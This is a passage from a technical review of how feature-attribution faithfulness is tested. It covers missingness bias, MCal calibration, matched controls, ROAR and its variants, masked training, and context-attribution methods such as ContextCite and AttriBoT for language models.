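It measures the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class before and after masking. If *p*(*c*) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the share of masked inputs, then

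missingness bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln[*q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*)],

with the sum taken over all classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. If masking moved a classifier from an even split between "tumour" and "healthy" to 20% and 80%, the bias would be about 0.19 (an illustrative figure).

The measure counts some sensible behaviour as bias. Suppose a perfect classifier calls 60% of intact scans healthy. With the whole scan masked, its best guess is always "healthy", and the formula gives a bias of 0.51. The problem is less serious for the ResNet's "crossword" and "maze" predictions, because no ImageNet class is common enough to be an obvious default guess.

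MCal adjusts the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. It replaces the list of scores *z* for a masked input with *Wz* + *b*, where the matrix *W* and the list *b* contain adjustable numbers. The researchers fit these numbers so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the model's own answer for the intact one. A classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers, and the fitting can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. Since the bias changes with the amount removed, they fit a separate correction for each dose.

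On eight medical datasets covering images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the measured bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. It did not lower accuracy on intact inputs. On brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency scores of explanations from LIME and SHAP, another attribution method. Using a separate correction for each dose seems to account for much of its success, because a single correction for all doses usually did worse than retraining.

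MCal's success suggests that much of the bias in these models is a regular shift in the scores, which a linear formula can undo. But MCal cannot recover information that the scores no longer contain. If a mask disrupts a network so badly that the unmasked tissue has no influence on its output, adjusting the output will not help. MCal also needs the logits, which many commercial services do not provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes, as when a language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary. An auditor who uses MCal should also report the uncorrected curve, since users will be using the uncorrected model.

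### Matched control removal

A simpler remedy is to remove something irrelevant in the same way and measure how much the response falls. In an invented example, deleting the passage that contains the evidence lowers a language model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, a fall of 0.30. The auditor then restores that passage and deletes an equally long one about something else, and confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73, a fall of 0.22. Only the difference of 0.08 is attributable to the evidence. Without the control, the auditor would have attributed almost four times as much to it.

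The subtraction assumes that both deletions cause the same artefact and that the control passage contains nothing useful. Its result also depends on the scale of measurement. The evidence accounts for 27% of the original fall on the probability scale and 16% on the log-odds scale, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The sign of the result is the same on both scales, but the auditor should choose a scale before running the test.

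In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions along with Wikipedia passages. When they removed the passage linked to the answer in 64 cases, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 77.6 percentage points. In 59 of these cases they could also remove another passage of similar length that did not contain the answer. Accuracy was then 4.0 points higher than with all the passages in place, a difference within the range of chance. The masking itself therefore had a negligible effect here. The 77.6-point drop is not typical, because the researchers chose questions that models had earlier answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it.

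Basu and Chakraborty found the opposite pattern when they applied their test to steps of written reasoning from ten large models. They compared ordinary comprehensiveness scores with a test against random removals of equal size. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the ordinary score was favourable. One Llama model scored 0.95 for comprehensiveness on a set of common-sense questions, yet the chosen steps beat only 19% of the random selections. The researchers attribute the high scores to general damage to the input. That is probably part of the explanation, but randomly chosen reasoning steps are often useful too, so removing them also loses information. A random control can therefore overcorrect, and an auditor who wants to measure the artefact alone should pick control material known to be irrelevant.

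A control that removes irrelevant material of the same length as the evidence may still be a poor match. A passage at the start of a prompt can affect the model differently from one in the middle, and deleting the earlier one moves more of the text that follows. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) varies the position of the evidence, the length of the context and the similarity of the irrelevant passages to the evidence. A careful control should hold all three constant. In brain scans, some patches at the edge are already black, so blacking them out changes nothing, and a control that includes them will underestimate the drop caused by masking itself.

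The evidence and control passages can also play different roles in the text. If the evidence passage introduces "the enzyme" and later sentences refer back to it, deleting it makes those sentences unclear, while deleting a self-contained control paragraph about the laboratory's history does not. The auditor would then attribute to the evidence a drop that comes partly from broken references. The auditor would also overestimate the effect of the evidence if the control passage had been leading the model towards a wrong answer, because deleting that passage helps the model and so hides some of the drop caused by masking.

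Several control passages are better than one, because they show how much the result depends on which passage is chosen. If ten controls in the invented case had produced falls of between 0.12 and 0.31, the fall of 0.30 after removing the evidence would not stand out. The auditor also needs new controls at every dose, because the artefact usually grows with the amount removed. If most of the prompt is evidence, there is too little other text to provide controls at high doses. When the evidence takes up 300 words of a 400-word prompt, the other 100 words can serve as a control for at most the first third of the curve.

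## Does retraining the model after each removal fix the problem?

Instead of using matched controls to measure and subtract the damage that masking does, researchers can train a new model on masked inputs. Masked test inputs then resemble its training data, so missingness bias is less likely. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version of this approach, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

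### How ROAR works

ROAR evaluates attribution methods. The researcher trains a classifier on ordinary images, then uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. In each image, the researcher replaces the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with an average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. Repeating this at several doses gives a curve of accuracy against dose, which should fall steeply if the ranking is good, because the new network has little left to learn from. For comparison, the researcher also ranks the pixels at random and with an edge filter.

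Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on the ResNet-50 network with three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). They masked the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels. A companion test kept those pixels and masked the rest, which brought the total to 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each dataset, 2,700 in all, because networks with different random starting weights turn out slightly different.

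In the control, masking 90% of the pixels at random reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, so missing information can explain only a small part of the original fall.

Retraining also changed the results for three common attribution methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient). Without retraining, they seemed to work, because accuracy dropped quickly when the pixels they ranked highest were removed. After retraining, all three did worse than the random ranking at every dose on every dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, easily beat the random ranking.

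To check ROAR where they knew the right answer, Hooker and colleagues built a toy dataset with 16 features:

*x* = *a*·*z*/10 + *d*·*η* + *ε*/10, with label 1 if *z* > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here *z* is the signal that determines the label, *η* is noise shared by all the features, and *ε* is separate noise in each feature. The lists *a* and *d* contain fixed random numbers, but *a* is zero after its first four entries, so only four features carry the signal. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. The accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 of these features, 75% of the total.

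### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network, with the same architecture but trained on different data, while the auditor wants to know about the original. The new network's accuracy shows how much useful information the masked images still contain, but that information may not be what the original network used. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, already described ROAR as a test of which features matter for a model's learning across a whole dataset.

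Networks trained on masked images can behave very differently from ordinary ones. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), classifiers trained on a random 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, classified only 38.66% of intact pictures correctly. These classifiers had not been trained on intact pictures, just as ordinary networks are not trained on masked ones. The paper warns that a model trained on so few pixels may not rely on the same features as one trained on full images.

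Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that ROAR is still informative. If accuracy drops after retraining, they say, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, either those pixels weren't useful to the original network or the image contains the same information elsewhere. They expect testing at many doses to reveal the second case, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

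Accuracy after retraining doesn't reliably show what the original network depended on. It can drop because the mask removed information that the original network never learned to use, and it can stay high even when the original network depended heavily on what was removed. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, although the lungs also show the disease. An accurate attribution method ranks the tag first. After the researcher masks the tags and retrains, the new network learns to detect the disease from the lungs, and its accuracy stays high. The attribution method therefore gets a poor score, even though it found the kind of shortcut that an auditor is looking for. Masking more of the image doesn't help much, because accuracy will drop only when the masks reach the lungs, which the original network ignored.

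The toy dataset contains a subtler case of the same problem. The 12 features without signal contain no information about the label on their own, but they contain the shared noise *η*, so a model can use them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four features. The best linear model for these data does this. If the 12 features are removed without retraining, the model can no longer subtract the noise and its accuracy falls, so the fall reflects a real dependence on their content. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. The flat ROAR curve correctly shows that the remaining data still contain enough information to predict the label, but it doesn't show that the original model used the 12 removed features.

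There is an ideal case in which retraining gives the right answer. The benchmark in the previous section was *F*(*s*), the original model's average output over realistic fillings of the gap, where *s* is the part of the input that survives. If the original model's output for every intact input is the true probability of the label, P(*y* | *x*), then

*F*(*s*) = E[P(*y* | *x*) | *s*] = P(*y* | *s*),

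and P(*y* | *s*) is what a retrained model learns to output, given enough data. For a perfect model, then, ROAR measures the loss of information correctly, as long as the position of the mask reveals nothing by itself. The two quantities can differ widely for a model that uses its evidence badly, and those are the models that auditors most need to catch.

### A two-bit counterexample

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves that an importance map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a map that perfectly reveals what the model treats as important. In the paper's example, each input consists of two random bits, and the label is the first bit. The model treats either the first or the second bit as important, with equal probability. The accurate map gives that bit a score of 2 and the other a 1. The dose is 50%, so ROAR sets the higher-scoring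 bit to 0 and trains a new model on the result.

Song and colleagues then process the map without looking at the model or the data. They replace the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with slightly less than the sum. Since the scores 1 and 2 always add up to 3, the processed map is the same whichever bit the model treats as important, and it ranks the first bit higher.

| Bit the model treats as important | Accuracy after retraining, honest map | Accuracy after retraining, processed map |
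|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 50% |

ROAR gives a map a better score when the retrained model is less accurate. When the second bit is important to the original model, the honest map removes that bit. The retrained model can still get the label from the first bit, so the honest map gets the worst possible score. The processed map always removes the label, so the retrained model can only guess. The processed map therefore scores better, even though it contains no information about the original model.

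The example is extreme, since a model that used only the second bit could do no better than chance. It still refutes the general claim that a better ROAR score means a more informative map. Song and colleagues base their wider argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If *Z* stands for the facts about the model, *A* for the original map and *Ã* for the processed one, then for a given input *X*,

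*I*(*Z*; *Ã* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A* | *X*).

Processing a map can't add information about the model, but it can improve the ROAR score, because the score depends on how much the masked image reveals about the label.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song and colleagues first tested whether this happens with real images by comparing two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One mask removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

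| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One solid block | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Neither mask depends on the model, yet the block would get a far better ROAR score, probably because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't do the same for a missing bird. An attribution method that produces compact masks therefore has an advantage, whether or not it identifies what the model uses.

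The researchers then smoothed the importance maps from several attribution methods and controls, using either a Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby. Across three datasets, nine maps and three doses, max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the Gaussian blur did so in 76. Among unsmoothed maps, those with less variation between neighbouring pixels also tended to score better. A linear fit of accuracy to this variation explained 82 to 95% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and dose.

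The counts of 74 and 76 show only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. Smoothing may also make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors, so some of the improvement could reflect greater accuracy. The comparison of random masks is better evidence of bias, because neither mask had any accuracy to improve. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning ROAR, but they advise researchers to report how smooth each map is alongside its score.

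### How a mask can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the masks themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the researcher masks the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The object is gone, but the new network can still get every answer right from the mask's position. The curve therefore stays flat, and the good method gets a bad score.

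To measure this on real images, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values from the pictures. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They express the problem as an equation, in which *x*′ is the masked image, *C* the class and *M* the mask:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

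The left side is the information about the class that the new network can use. The first term on the right is the part that comes from the surviving pixel values, which is what ROAR should measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add beyond the masked image. If every removed pixel has the same fill colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

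Negative importance scores cause a related leak, which *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls the sign issue. Many attribution methods give a negative score to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so these pixels stay in the image. Suppose fur is strong evidence for "dog" and weaker evidence for "cat". Fur gets a high score in photographs of dogs and is removed, but in photographs of cats it may get a negative score, since it favours "dog", and stay. Fur then appears only on cats in the new training set, and the retrained network learns to predict "cat" from fur.

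Cai and colleagues reproduced the finding that common attribution methods do worse than random under ROAR, and they blame this leak for much of the poor performance. One of the original results fits their explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which makes large negative scores rank high, the three basic methods did slightly better than random.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In three small experiments, Integrated Gradients ranked first on this test, as they expected from theory. But agreement with theory is weak support for a test meant to show whether theoretically attractive methods work. When they repeated the comparison on a larger vision transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, and found that it barely distinguished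 between attribution methods.

### ROAD

Rong and colleagues try to stop the leak by making the mask harder to detect. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the researcher solves for their values together.

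This made the results much more consistent. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the ranking of eight attribution methods depended heavily on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. The rank correlation between the two orders of removal, which would be 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.01. With the new filling it was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The researchers concluded that they could skip retraining, which cut the time to test one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

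ROAD doesn't retrain the model, so it tests the original network, which is a considerable advantage for an auditor. However, it depends on the filled images being familiar enough to that network. Averaging neighbouring pixels works much like a blur and has the same drawbacks. The higher correlations show that the test is more consistent, but it can still be biased. When Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment with ROAD, max-pooling improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the Gaussian blur in 78. The shape of the gaps still matters even with better filling, because a large gap is harder to fill than many scattered ones.

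Researchers still use ROAD to promote new attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method got the best overall ROAD score on all three ImageNet classifiers it tested. It also measures how well the heatmaps match the outlines of objects and treats this as further support for faithfulness. But a classifier may rely on the background, so matching the object is better evidence that a heatmap is plausible than that it is faithful.

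### Recursive ROAR for text

Text often repeats the same evidence. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that calls the movie "great" and then adds "I really liked it". If a model uses only "great", a faithful ranking puts that word first. After the researcher masks it and retrains, the new model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy doesn't drop and ROAR can't distinguish a faithful ranking from a bad one.

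In their version, recursive ROAR, the researcher masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, and computes new importance scores from it before masking the next 10%. If the retrained model now relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank that word near the top. On the toy dataset with 16 features, Madsen and colleagues used a linear model's weights as importance scores. Recursive ROAR matched the curve for the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

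The researchers score each curve by the area between it and the curve for random masking, divided by what that area would be if accuracy dropped immediately to its level with everything masked. A score of 100% matches this ideal, and a negative score is worse than random. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two types of model, an older recurrent network and RoBERTa (a transformer related to BERT). No measure was best across all datasets and models. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa and −13.9% with the recurrent network.

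Recursive ROAR has the same kind of leak as the fur example. If the researcher masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the negative label, the word remains mainly in positive reviews, and the new model can learn to treat it as evidence of a positive review. On one reading task, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly after 60% of the words were removed. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make an importance score look less faithful than it is, which would make a good result more trustworthy than a bad one.

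They also acknowledge that recursive ROAR evaluates a model architecture, not a particular trained model. It can help a researcher choose an attribution method for RoBERTa on a given task, but it can't show whether a hospital's copy of RoBERTa relied on a particular sentence.

### Training one model to expect masks

A developer can avoid this problem by training a model once on randomly masked inputs and deploying that same model. Hase, Xie and Bansal propose this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), but for a different reason from the one behind ROAR. They point out that if a given model becomes less confident after an edit, the edit caused the change. Asking what would have happened if the mask had been familiar means asking about a different model.

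Hase and colleagues argue that a model's response to unfamiliar masks depends on things that should not affect an explanation, such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in training, yet the importance of every word depends on the model's output for that token. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people take them to describe what the model learned from data.

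Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every example to the training data, keeping the label and a random 5 to 50% of the words. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but it reduced the accuracy lost when random words were missing by up to 22.9 points. It also made the choice of removal operator matter much less. With ordinary training, filling the gaps with words suggested by a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best operator did, even though this method resembles the conditional replacement that theory recommends.

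Counterfactual Training also lowered the comprehensiveness score of LIME's explanations on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, from 52.02 to 36.25 points. Unfamiliar masks probably caused part of the ordinary model's larger drop in confidence. But the difference between the scores doesn't measure this effect alone, because training on incomplete text may also teach a model to rely less on any particular word.

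Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to every dose. In half of each training batch, they masked a different share of the words in each example, from 0 to 100%, and they left the other half intact. When every word is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this after ordinary training but effectively reached it after masked training. Average accuracy on intact text across the 16 datasets did not fall, although a few training runs on artificial reading tasks failed.

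Training on random masks doesn't guarantee that the masks in an audit will be familiar to the model, since an attribution method may select words in an unusual pattern. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the model's internal activations on the audit inputs with its activations on randomly masked text. Only the models trained with masking passed this check consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the masks are familiar, but failing would have been a clear warning. For tests that use masking, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires exposure to masked contexts in training as part of its definition of a faithful attribution.

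If a model is already in use, researchers can fine-tune a copy. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one copy with random masks and uses it to test every attribution method. Because the training masks are random, they can't reveal the class as ROAR's masks do. The test also never removes a larger share than was removed in training. To check the method, the researchers damaged attribution methods by known amounts, and F-Fidelity recovered the correct order better than earlier tests did. Cai and colleagues use a more restricted version, KAFT-C, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the network's final layer. The layers that extract image features don't change, so the test stays closer to the original network.

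| Version | Model whose response the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| ROAR | A new model for every ranking and dose |
| Recursive ROAR | A new model for every ranking and dose, which also supplies the next importance scores |
| ROAD | The original model |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy of the original |
| KAFT-C | The original with a new final layer for every ranking and dose |
| Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning | The deployed model, if the developer trained it this way before release |

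*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. That judgment is reasonable for comparing attribution methods across a dataset, if the researcher also checks for leaks and smoothness. An auditor who wants to know whether one particular model relied on its evidence needs a test of that model, which rules out ROAR and recursive ROAR. Masked training meets this need only if the developer chose it before release, and an outside auditor of a commercial language model usually has no say in its training.

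## Does deleting context show whether a language model used it?

An outside auditor of a commercial language model can still choose what goes into its prompt. Many models answer from documents that a user or a search system supplies, so the auditor can delete a document, paragraph or sentence and measure how likely the model is to give its original answer again. For this measurement, the model assigns a probability to each token of the original answer instead of writing a new one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer.

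Researchers usually report the change as a difference in logarithms. For example, if a deletion lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.10, the drop is ln 0.80 − ln 0.10, or 2.08. A drop of 0.69 means the answer has become half as likely.

This measure depends on the exact wording of the answer. Suppose a model copies "myocardial infarction" from a passage but would write "heart attack" without it. Deleting the passage makes the original wording much less likely, even though the diagnosis is the same. The auditor should therefore also let the model answer again without the passage and check whether the meaning has changed.

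### ContextCite

A prompt with 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ possible combinations of deletions, far too many to test. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test a small random sample of them and fit a simple formula to the results. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in the prompt. For each random subset, the researchers record the probability *p* of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, because a linear formula could otherwise predict probabilities above 1 or below 0. They then fit

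ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score.

ContextCite gives each sentence a weight using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences, which the researchers found was often the case. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite traced the answer to two sentences using 32 random subsets of the text, too few for ordinary regression to determine 98 weights. The effect of deleting both sentences was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

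To grade the scores, the researchers delete the *k* highest-scoring sentences together and measure

top-*k* drop = ln *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − ln *p*(*R* | *C* without the top *k*, *Q*),

where *R* is the original answer, *C* the supplied text and *Q* the question. This is the comprehensiveness score on a logarithmic scale. They also check whether the fitted formula correctly ranks the effects of new random deletions. Using 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning, for two models on three datasets.

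A high score means that a sentence helped cause the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call identifying such sentences contributive attribution, as distinct from corroborative attribution, which means identifying text that supports the answer, as a citation does. If a model misreads a sentence and therefore makes a false claim, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

One of their tests shows why the difference matters. They planted text in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a small model refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to one of the article's original sentences, about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had identified the right cause.

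Deleting a sentence can break references too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. The method can also miss indirect causes. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", a test of the second statement leaves the first in place. The model can then work out the age from what it already wrote, so the test may not credit the source of the birth date.

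### Leave-one-out and AttriBoT

For supplied documents, leave-one-out scores source *i* as follows:

scoreᵢ = ln *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − ln *p*(*R* | *C* without source *i*, *Q*).

ContextCite estimates a sentence's effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, whereas leave-one-out measures it when all the others are present. With 98 sentences, nearly all of ContextCite's random subsets keep between 35% and 65% of the text. The two methods can therefore disagree, particularly when several sources contain the same fact. Neither alone produces a dose-response curve, because leave-one-out stays near a dose of zero and ContextCite near 50%. To get a curve, an auditor has to rank the sources by score and delete them cumulatively.

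Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full text. In one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the articles average about 166 sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of reducing the cost:

- Deleting a sentence doesn't affect the model's calculations for the text before it, so they store and reuse those calculations. This made the test about 1.6 times faster and left the scores almost unchanged.
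- They delete whole paragraphs first, and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the score of a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- They have a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. The correlation with the large model's own scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.
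- They can also use the small model only to discard unimportant sources, and let the large model score the rest.

Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Using the small model is the riskiest method for an auditor because, as in ROAR, the test then measures a different model. A small model probably knows fewer facts, so it may need a passage that the large model could do without. The high correlations suggest this didn't distort most scores, but an auditor may care about a single passage, whose score could still be distorted.

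Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens have little effect on the output. They tested the method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The method reduces the model's attention to each token instead of deleting the token, so it requires access to the model's internals.

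ContextCite and AttriBoT need less access, but they still need the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through an API typically don't provide that probability. Auditors of commercial models often have to count right and wrong answers instead.

### What the model already knows

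A language model may also answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, rather than from the supplied text. If the question is what the capital of France is, deleting a passage that gives the answer will hardly affect the model's response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that ContextCite can therefore give a low score to a sentence that fully supports the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned copies of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those texts and three from a collection left out of the fine-tuning. ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third deletion method gave the passages lower scores after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed considerably, with an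 overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 between a model's rankings before and after, where 1 means identical rankings. Fine-tuning on anything might change the rankings somewhat, so new knowledge may not explain all of the change.

The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned. They assumed that if deleting a relevant passage barely changes the answer, the model must already know what it contains. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't surprising, since the methods weren't designed for this task and a useless passage can also get a low score.

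Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful when the text overlaps with the model's training data. That is too harsh if a score is supposed to measure the effect of deletion, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage. Their criticism is fair if a reader takes a low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant, because deleting the passage from the context doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training.

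A correct answer after deletion doesn't show that the model ignored the passage when it was there. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether an answer came from the supplied text or from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. When either source would have been enough to answer the question, the probes classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the text. When the text was unrelated to the question, they classified 92% as coming from stored knowledge. If the probes are right, models often use a passage even when they could have answered without it.

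### Results of 250 cancer trials

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) combined deletion with a test that changes the text. They collected reports of 250 randomised cancer trials, published in seven major medical journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial had one primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. They asked three commercial models to label each trial "positive" if it met that endpoint and "negative" if it didn't. Since 146 of the trials were positive, always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

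The researchers supplied the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, a string of letters and numbers that identifies a paper. They also rewrote the abstracts to report the opposite result, and tested these with and without the original DOI. For the rewritten abstracts, the correct answer matches the new text.

| Accuracy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
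| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed result and original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The middle dose still contains evidence, so the first three rows only resemble a dose-response curve. Some titles state the result. Others may give hints, such as the type of treatment, or help the model recognise a famous trial. Explicit results probably explain only a small part of the accuracy, because the researchers had to edit only 13 titles when they reversed the results. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" to everything else would have had an accuracy of at most 0.64. Deletion alone can't show how much of the rest of the accuracy came from hints and how much from recognition.

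The DOI row also differs from an ordinary high dose because the researchers replaced the evidence with a DOI that wasn't in the original prompt. A DOI contains almost no information about a trial's result, yet it seems to have helped the models. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 76% of the positive trials and 55% of the negative ones. If its guesses were unrelated to the results, these two percentages would add up to about 100, whatever the mix of answers. They added up to 131 for GPT-5.2, 130 for Gemini and 126 for Claude.

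The models may have remembered particular trials, but a DOI can also reveal the publisher, the journal and sometimes the year. These details could help if some journals publish more positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between papers, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year, to distinguish memory from the use of such patterns.

### What reversing the result adds

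Deleting the abstracts shows how well the models can do without them, but not which source the models follow when an abstract contradicts what they already know. The reversed abstracts test this, and all three models nearly always followed the text. This also meets the definition of reliance, because changing the content changed the answer.

Adding the original DOI to the reversed abstracts lowered accuracy by 0.01 for Gemini and Claude and not at all for GPT-5.2. Windisch and colleagues read this as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text. The evidence is weak because a drop of 0.01 is only two or three trials out of 250, and the models' answers can vary from run to run.

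Deletion and reversal are most informative together:

| | The answer follows the reversed text | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate without the text | The model can answer without the text but gives it priority | The model probably uses parametric knowledge, or has rejected the edit |
| Near chance without the text | The model needs the text and uses its content | The model may be using a different part of the text |

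A model can belong in different cells for different questions. GPT-5.2 may have learned the outcome of a famous trial in training but not that of an obscure one, so the auditor should compare the two tests question by question.

The result of a reversal also depends on how believable the new text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies whose results appear to conflict. In one, which replaced names in existing passages, models kept the answers they had learned in training 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages arguing for the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A reversed trial result is easy to believe, and the abstracts stated it plainly, which may partly explain why the models followed it so consistently. Windisch and colleagues caution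 that models may cope less well with incomplete or subtly contradictory evidence.

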